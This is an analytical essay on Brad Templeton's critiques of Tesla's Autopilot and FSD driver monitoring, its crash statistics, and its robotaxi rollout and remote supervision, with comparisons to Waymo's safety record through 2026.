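Reuters reported in *Automakers Using Tech to Keep Drivers Alert Following Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2017) that other carmakers were already using cameras and sensors that track drooping heads. Templeton had recommended an eye-tracking camera the year before, along with harsher measures. He suggested that a car could disable Autopilot, temporarily or permanently, if its driver set off too many warnings. It could also stage a harmless mistake, such as drifting a few inches towards an empty lane, and check whether the driver corrected it. He admitted that a braking error would be harder to stage safely, and suggested briefly showing an "intervene now" message on the windscreen instead, though drivers might learn to game it.

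By 2020 Templeton saw no technical excuse for leaving out camera-based driver monitoring, since GM had it and the Model 3 already had a camera facing the cabin. He thought it would have prevented a number of Tesla crashes and probably most or all of the fatal ones. That goes beyond the evidence, because a warning helps only if the driver looks up in time. One reader objected that good monitoring was harder than Templeton suggested and would divert effort from making the driver unnecessary. Templeton was willing to let owners switch the monitoring off and accept more liability, and he opposed storing the video without their consent. He also said he would happily keep his eyes on the road if he could take his hands off the wheel.

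SlashGear's *Smarter Autopilot Attention Tracking Reportedly Vetoed By Tesla Execs* covered a Wall Street Journal report that Tesla had rejected eye tracking. Musk disputed the account, saying Tesla had rejected it because it was ineffective, not because of the cost. Tesla still began monitoring drivers with the cabin camera in 2021, and it started suspending FSD testers who ignored repeated warnings, much as Templeton had proposed five years earlier.

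In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and a suspension for drivers who kept ignoring them. In April 2024 NHTSA wrote that a weak engagement system had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough.

Tesla has since relaxed its rule about keeping hands on the wheel. From 2024, FSD could drop the steering-wheel reminders while the camera detected that the driver was watching the road, as Templeton had wanted. In December 2025, however, Musk said that FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. That gives up the requirement that matters for safety, which is that drivers watch the road, and nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel.

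Tesla's marketing encourages the same relaxation. In June 2026, Electrek criticised company posts that called FSD "your personal chauffeur" and promised to give drivers back their time. In November, DaSilva mocked version 15's new animated display as something to watch instead of the road (*Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'*, 2026).

Tesla answers that the driver is responsible and knows it. *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), which Tesla first posted in the week of the recall, discusses a crash that killed Naibel Benavides in Florida. The driver was pressing the accelerator to hold 60 mph where Autopilot had limited the car to 45, and a message on the screen had warned him that cruise control would not brake. He later testified that he knew the car was his responsibility. A Miami jury nevertheless found Tesla one-third responsible in August 2025. Knowing that they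 are responsible doesn't keep drivers attentive, so his testimony only partly answers the concern about complacency.

### Owners and professional safety drivers

Templeton, once a safety driver himself, accepts testing immature software on public roads. He wrote in 2022 that every team has done it and that, Uber aside, their safety record has been better than that of ordinary human drivers. But other teams train employees for the job and start with two in each car, while Tesla uses ordinary owners. Uber had cut its crews to one, and its driver was watching TV before the fatal crash. Training only partly solves the problem of inattention because, as Templeton warned in 2016, professionals also grow complacent when a system is very good.

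Templeton still concluded in 2022 that calls to stop Tesla were "not appropriate" as long as the public faced no greater risk than from ordinary driving, though he added that Tesla was "skating near the edge". Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* was more critical in 2021, because owners who test software also put other people at risk. Templeton had raised the same problem after Brown's death, and wanted a higher standard, though not an absolute one, for risks to others.

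*California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) also raised a legal objection, arguing that the state's testing rules cover unfinished automated systems even when a human supervises them. Templeton mentioned this argument without adopting it. His own criterion was whether people were getting hurt more often than in normal driving, and judging that requires crash figures that allow a fair comparison.

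### What Tesla's Autopilot figures compare

For the last quarter of 2019, Tesla reported one accident per 3.07 million miles with Autopilot engaged. With Autopilot off but active safety features such as automatic braking on, it reported one per 2.10 million. For comparison, it gave a national figure of one crash per 479,000 miles. Templeton pointed out that the national figure counts crashes reported to the police, whereas Tesla would not say what it counted as an accident. He suspected it counted only crashes in which an airbag went off, which would leave out many that the police record.

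Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids that problem but doesn't account for road type. MIT researcher Brian Reimer had found that about 94% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with about 40% of other miles. Freeways have no crossings or oncoming traffic, and their death rate per mile is about a third of that on other roads. Templeton assumed that the same ratio held for accidents in general.

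The correction amounts to counting three freeway miles as one ordinary mile. This reduces the average distance per accident from 2.10 million miles to about 1.54 million without Autopilot, and from 3.07 million to about 1.15 million with it. Autopilot is almost 50% ahead in Tesla's raw figures, but after the correction its drivers have accidents somewhat more often. Templeton called the result "a slight loss or a wash".

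Several readers attacked Templeton's assumption that freeways are three times safer per mile than other roads, and he agreed that it was an estimate. Supervised and manual driving are equally safe if the ratio is about 1.9, and manual driving does better at any higher ratio. Templeton thought the true ratio was between two and five, and within that range it affects the size of manual driving's advantage but not whether there is one. At two there is practically no difference, and at five a manually driven Tesla goes almost twice as far between accidents. He asked Tesla several times for accident figures by road type, but it declined to provide them.

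Tesla's later numbers are harder to explain by road type alone. In its 2024 defence, Tesla cited one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022 and one per 1.40 million without it. If the mix of roads had stayed the same, Autopilot would still have about 1.8 times as many miles per crash after Templeton's correction. But Tesla no longer gave a separate figure for driving with Autopilot off and active safety features on, which Templeton had relied on for his comparison. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from Autopilot and how much from automatic braking.

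Tesla called its data "incontrovertible" and said it would be morally indefensible to withhold the technology from more customers. But in January 2023 it had revised its past crash rates after finding double-counted events and invalid mileage records.

### Koopman on the 2025 FSD data

In November 2025 Tesla published similar figures for FSD, claiming seven times fewer collisions, both major and minor. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, examined the method in detail in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He approved of Tesla's decisions to separate highways from other roads and to count crashes regardless of blame.

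Templeton mainly objects to the baseline Tesla uses. Tesla reported one major collision per 8.9 million highway miles on FSD and compared it with a US average of one per 1.5 million. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. Teslas driven manually with active safety features on went about 5 million miles between major collisions. FSD went 1.8 times as far as those cars, compared with 5.9 times as far as the US average.

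Even the smaller advantage may not be real. Drivers are likely to use FSD on easier stretches and in better conditions, and Koopman cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, which leaves some of the hardest miles to the human. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A very violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. Koopman's point about road classification is weaker, because he compares Tesla's collision rates with government death rates on rural roads, and the two can differ for other reasons.

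Templeton does not claim that FSD is dangerous. He writes that a fair comparison might or might not show that it makes driving riskier. Outsiders cannot check, because Tesla has the relevant details redacted from the crash reports that NHTSA publishes.

Tesla's *Article 39*, prepared for its European application, provides some of what Templeton asked for in 2020. It separates collisions on highways, arterial roads, urban collectors and local streets, and compares FSD with manual driving both with and without active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot directly control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving scenario. These factors are the most likely to influence when an owner switches FSD on, so Koopman's objection about easy miles still applies.

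Tesla's public claims carry fewer qualifications. In June 2026, after reports blamed FSD for a crash at 73 mph, Ashok Elluswamy said that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that Tesla self-driving was "far safer than manual driving", measured over 10 billion miles, according to Tesla North (2026). With that many miles, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still result from a biased comparison.

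All these figures measure a human and software working together, so a good record may be due to the owner. Templeton wrote in January 2026 that one supervised car can be 99.9% of the way to driving alone and another only 0.1%, and that outsiders will struggle to tell them apart. He allowed that Tesla's internal version could be nearly ready, but wondered why a company so fond of boasting would keep the data to itself. Hetzner (2025) noted in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing* that observers had to rely on crowd-sourced reports from owners because Tesla did not release its data.

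### Two hundred perfect drives

Owners often cite their own experience as evidence instead. In one account published by CleanTechnica (2026), a driver who spent most of three months using version 14 around a small town in northern Wisconsin found it amazing compared with version 12. Templeton counters that people who see 200 perfect drives in a row think the car is almost there, when it is "only 1% of the way".

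A car that completes 200 drives without a failure could still be failing on about one drive in 67. If it fails on a fraction p of its drives, the chance of 200 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. When statisticians have seen no failures, they use 3 divided by the number of trials as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%.

According to Templeton's 2026 article, human drivers have a minor crash about every 150,000 miles. If an average drive is ten miles, that is one crash in 15,000 drives. It would take 45,000 drives without a failure to show with the same confidence that a car does at least as well. By the same calculation, Hogan's 145 miles show only that the car needs rescuing no more often than about once every 48 miles.

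A nearly perfect car would also complete 200 drives, so the argument doesn't show that FSD is bad. The calculation also assumes independent trials, so 200 trips along the same commute are weaker evidence than 200 varied ones. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing how often, across its whole fleet, a human had to prevent a crash.

### The 25-fold claim for version 15

Tesla instead published a ratio, claiming a 25-fold improvement for version 15. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla left out the starting rate and the driving conditions. A car that had needed a critical intervention every 40 miles would now need one every 1,000, which would be a huge improvement but still far too often for the car to operate without a driver.

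Templeton responded in *Tesla FSD V15 Offers Stunning Visualizations That Distract From "25x*. According to the machine-written summary on his site, he argues that such a big jump implies version 14 performed poorly, because progress usually levels off as a system approaches superhuman safety. His suspicion is reasonable, though fixing one common type of error could also produce a sudden jump.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Electrek estimated version 15 would drive roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. Dividing by 25 gives about 2,000 miles for version 14. Not every critical intervention prevents a crash, so neither number converts directly into a crash rate. In 2016, Templeton suggested that a company might tell drivers to stop supervising once its system went 200,000 miles or more per intervention, four times Electrek's estimate.

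## Tesla's robotaxis: crashes and hidden supervision

Tesla postponed its robotaxi unveiling from 8 August 2024 to October. That August, Templeton wrote in *Could Tesla Run A Robotaxi With Human Operators Inside?* (2024) that the company was not "remotely close" to operating one. FSD still had trouble completing a dozen trips in a row without human help, while Waymo was doing 100,000 trips a week and did not yet consider itself ready for production. Templeton also saw little sign that Tesla was building the local operations a taxi service needs, so he suggested that it start with human operators in the cars.

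### The 2024 proposal

Templeton announced three levels for this service but listed four:

1. A person does all the driving, as for Uber, but Tesla owns, charges and maintains the car. The driver can also use it privately when off duty.
2. The person supervises FSD, after passing tests of driving quality, and the trips produce training data.
3. FSD drives alone on some roads, including most freeways. The person takes over for difficult streets, construction zones and bad weather, and is otherwise free to read or sometimes sleep, on reduced pay.
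4. The car runs empty, and Tesla has a robotaxi service.

He assumed that the car costs 20 cents a mile to run and the attendant costs $10 an hour. He estimated that a ten-mile ride would cost Tesla about $3 for the car and $3 to $6 for the attendant, while Uber usually charges more than $25. The $3 presumably includes driving between passengers, since ten miles at 20 cents is only $2. Even at twice his estimate, $12 to $18, the ride would be cheaper than an Uber, though he was comparing Tesla's costs with a fare that includes Uber's overheads and profit.

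The attendant accounts for at least half of the cost in this estimate, so Tesla saves a lot by removing the attendant, but much less if it moves that person to an office to watch the same car.

### From Austin to the Cybercab

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 or 12 cars, a flat fare of $4.20 and an employee in each passenger seat, according to Fortune (2025). Musk said people would also monitor the fleet remotely (Kirkham, Shirouzu and Levy, 2025, *How Tesla plans to remotely control its robotaxis*). In September, Tesla moved the employees to the driver's seat. By late October, the Austin cars had driven 250,000 miles, and a separate service in the San Francisco Bay Area, also with safety drivers, had driven over a million.

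In December people in Austin saw robotaxis with nobody inside, and Elluswamy confirmed they were Tesla's. The Austin fleet then had 31 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing*, while Musk's year-end goal was 500.

Passengers began riding without an employee in the car on 22 January 2026. Elluswamy said only "a few" cars were involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The Drive reported that a rider's video showed chase cars with safety monitors inside following the taxi. Gizmodo found that Tesla fans had searched Austin for one of the new rides without success. Musk had accurately announced drives with no safety monitor "in the car", but Elluswamy called the vehicles "unsupervised". In a Forbes article reproduced in *Self-driving expert on statistics for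 Waymo, Tesla*, Templeton counted the chase cars among Tesla's "tricks to mislead".

In April Templeton was still asking whether Tesla had a robotaxi. EVwire reported that Tesla started service in Dallas and Houston that month with no employee aboard from the first day, although with very few cars. The previous October, Tesla had planned to keep a safety driver in the cars for the first three months in each new city.

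The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in early September (Condon, 2026, *'A Storm of Cybercabs'*). US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and a day after the launch, regulators were investigating how Tesla had certified the Cybercab (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). TechRadar noted that Tesla's other robotaxis often still had a human monitor behind the wheel.

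By December 2026 the driverless service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas and were due in Miami on 10 December. The size of the driverless fleet is less certain. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a count of more than 1,300 vehicles from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines riders' reports with public records. Tesla says it has over 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). But EVwire reported that in the summer the tracker had also counted about 657 Bay Area cars with safety drivers. If its total still includes them, many of the Texas Cybercabs are not yet carrying passengers.

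### An empty seat and an unsupervised car

Templeton considers unsupervised driving on ordinary roads the biggest and hardest step in building a robocar. In *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?* (2025), he explained that a company can empty the car without taking this step. The German company Vay, for example, delivers empty cars to customers in Las Vegas with a remote human at the controls. He ranked the possible arrangements by comparing the car to a learner driver:

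| Who oversees the car | What that person can do | The equivalent in a driving lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the wheel | Take over completely | An instructor with a full second set of controls |
| Safety driver in the right seat | Brake, or grab the wheel | An instructor with a brake pedal |
| Remote supervisor | Watch live and step in, with sluggish controls | The same instructor, with a learner who can brake and pull over when told |
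| Remote monitor | Watch live and press the brake, perhaps after a delay | An instructor with only a slow brake, and a learner who can handle the basics |
| Remote adviser | Answer when the car asks for help | An instructor reading in the back seat |

A robotaxi with a remote monitor or a chase car is still supervised, even with no employee on board, while a car with only a remote adviser is unsupervised. Taking the employee out of the car is still progress, because data networks sometimes fail and a remotely supervised car must then keep itself safe without help, at least briefly.

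Templeton thinks companies should monitor their first empty cars remotely. He wrote that Cruise, a former rival, was known to have done so, and he expected that Waymo had too. In his view, remote monitoring with a stop button made the move to an empty car more gradual, "a slope to climb" instead of a leap. But he objects to calling a car unsupervised when it is monitored this way.

Templeton applied this reasoning to Tesla's newest car in *Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Is Probably Not Unsupervised*. He wrote that every self-driving project watches its cars remotely when it first removes the employee from them, and he also pointed to Tesla's silence about remote supervision. In December 2025 he had cited more specific evidence. A June 2025 photograph of Tesla's control room showed consoles with steering wheels, and Tesla had advertised for programmers to build remote driving systems. This is good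 evidence that Tesla can drive its cars remotely, but it does not establish that somebody watches each one.

Tesla told investors in July 2026 that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* also argues in Tesla's favour that, by filing robotaxi crash reports with NHTSA, the company was asserting that the cars had no human operator, on board or remote. This is weak evidence, because Tesla filed the same reports when its employees were sitting in the cars.

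Riders' reports are better evidence that the employees have left. Robotaxi Tracker recorded 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over two weeks in August, and none had a monitor aboard, according to The Verge's *Tesla Robotaxis appear to go fully unsupervised in Austin*. If those rides were typical, at most about 2% of Austin rides still had a monitor. But riders can't see whether someone is supervising the car remotely. Some rides earlier in the year had looked unsupervised while remote human drivers were connected to the cars, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

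In August a rider in Austin filmed a Tesla creeping up to a row of plastic posts, reversing, creeping forward again and then driving through them. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* pointed out that nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator took part. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff intervene or how many cars each covers.

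In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found five crashes in NHTSA's data in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla, three of them after 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely.

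These crashes confirm Templeton's suspicion that Tesla was equipped for remote driving. They don't prove him right about live supervision, because an operator who takes over to move a stuck car was not necessarily watching before it stopped.

The growth of the fleet gives some reason to doubt that Tesla still watches every car. It could easily assign one person to each of ten cars, but 1,000 cars on the road would need 1,000 people on every shift. Templeton himself says that constant monitoring is not commercially practical and that companies eventually stop. His inference that Tesla was "probably" watching every car was sound for a newly launched car, but it becomes less convincing as the fleet grows. One person might also watch several cars at once. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the ratio of monitors to cars.

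### Templeton's crash comparison

In October 2025, when a Tesla employee still rode with every Austin passenger, Templeton compared Tesla's crashes with Waymo's. He counted three crashes that were probably Tesla's fault in about 200,000 miles, or one per 67,000. An analysis of Waymo's unsupervised driving suggested one at-fault crash per 2.3 million miles. In *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions*, he called Tesla's result poor for an unsupervised system and "off-the-charts poor" for a supervised one.

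Three crashes are too few for a precise rate. If crashes occur at random at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, or between one per 320,000 miles and one per 23,000.

Even the better end of that range is about seven times worse than Waymo's figure. At Waymo's rate, 200,000 miles would produce 0.09 at-fault crashes on average, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 10,000. Tesla's cars also had an employee aboard to prevent crashes, which should have given them an advantage over Waymo's. Templeton told a reader that the number "should be zero with a safety driver".

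He had to estimate the mileage. He derived an average of 2,000 miles a day from Tesla's figures, which would mean the cars had driven about 170,000 miles by 15 September, the date of the last crash report he used. That would make the crash rate slightly worse.

Templeton's judgment of fault is more open to dispute, because Tesla had redacted the descriptions in its reports. He corrected his article after counting a crash that was not Tesla's fault. If he was also wrong about one of the remaining three, the better end of the range would be one at-fault crash per 830,000 miles, still much worse than Waymo's figure. Waymo's figure comes from a separate analysis, which may have used different criteria for fault.

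A reader who owned Tesla shares insisted that there had been only two tiny bumps and no injury. Templeton replied that the Tesla had to be towed after the injury crash, though he agreed that the other two crashes happened at low speed. *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers* found that in four of the first nine reported incidents the robotaxi was moving at 2 mph or less. Templeton's comparison is therefore a better measure of how often Tesla's cars hit things than of how dangerous they were.

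### The crash record in 2026

Tesla was still withholding the crash descriptions in February 2026 as "confidential business information", according to Fortune (2026). More detail has since become public, so Motorhead could read what happened in the crashes involving remote operators. Motorhead counted 43 reported crashes of Tesla's robotaxis from July 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 24 involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly two million miles.

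| Cars | Crashes counted | Number | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, employee aboard, to September 2025 (Templeton) | Probably Tesla's fault | 3 | About 200,000 | 67,000 |
| Tesla robotaxis, as of February 2026 (Fortune) | All reported | 14 | About 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Tesla, driverless, January to September 2026 (Motorhead) | All reported | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 83,000 |
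| Waymo, unsupervised (Templeton) | Waymo's fault | Not given | Not given | 2.3 million |

The driverless figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused. Motorhead blames Tesla for the three crashes since January in which remote operators were driving. If all three involved driverless cars and no other crash was Tesla's fault, the at-fault rate would be about one crash per 670,000 miles. The true rate is probably worse, since Tesla's software likely caused at least one of the others.

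The robotaxis' crash rate appears to have fallen in August and September. Motorhead argues that they are getting less safe, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars also drove much more. Tesla had reported just over 380,000 driverless miles by late July, and the cars must have covered about 1.5 million more by the end of September. That is roughly one crash per 50,000 miles up to July and one per 100,000 in August and September. This comparison assumes that the two mileage figures measure the same thing.

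Tesla's safety report for 22 January to 18 October lists no injuries caused by the service, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). But Motorhead found a driverless crash in that period that sent someone to hospital. Tesla may have left this crash out because another driver caused it, or because the car was not carrying passengers.

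Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covered eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, while the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver aboard.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

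On 2 December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles but did not say whether that included supervised driving. Driverless cars alone could have driven that far, but they would have needed to cover about eight million miles in the two months after September, or roughly 100 miles a day for each of 1,300 cars. If the total includes the supervised Bay Area cars, it is weak evidence of how safely Tesla's cars drive without a human.

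### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo has a much longer record but has had serious failures too. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May because its cars needed to handle construction zones better. A day earlier, it had stopped all service in four other cities because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas.

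Waymo later returned to the freeways, and the problem recurred. Three of its cars entered an active construction zone with workers present, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were closing a freeway. The California DMV then ordered Waymo off the state's freeways until it could show it had fixed the faults, according to a machine-written summary on Templeton's site. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that its cars had not hit anything.

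Templeton discussed the order in an article whose title is about when regulators should issue one. In 2022 he had judged Tesla's testing by whether it put the public at greater risk than ordinary driving does. By that standard, Waymo's overall injury record is a reason against a suspension. The DMV was concerned more narrowly with the danger to people working on a closed road, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence about that danger. The order applied only to freeways, so Waymo could continue on city streets.

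### How the 2024 forecast held up

Templeton was right that Tesla had a long way to go in August 2024. From then, Tesla took ten months to carry passengers with an employee aboard, 17 months to carry any without one, and about two years to make Austin's rides routinely driverless.

Templeton was partly right about how Tesla would introduce robotaxis. Tesla's first service resembled his proposal to have people supervise FSD, although it used employees rather than low-paid gig workers. Tesla never offered the intermediate service he described, in which an attendant rides along and takes over on difficult streets. Remote staff now do some of the attendant's work when a car gets stuck.

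Templeton was too pessimistic about how soon Tesla would run empty taxis. In 2024 he thought FSD was "some years" from driving unsupervised even on a decent subset of roads, and he expected empty taxis only after that. Tesla had them in several cities within two years. If people still watch those cars live, he could fairly say that Tesla has not finished the hardest step, but the cars are much closer to being robotaxis than he expected.

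Templeton also thought Tesla would probably need a new generation of hardware to run a robotaxi. Tesla has put driverless taxis on the road without its next chip, AI5, which is not due in volume until the second quarter of 2027.
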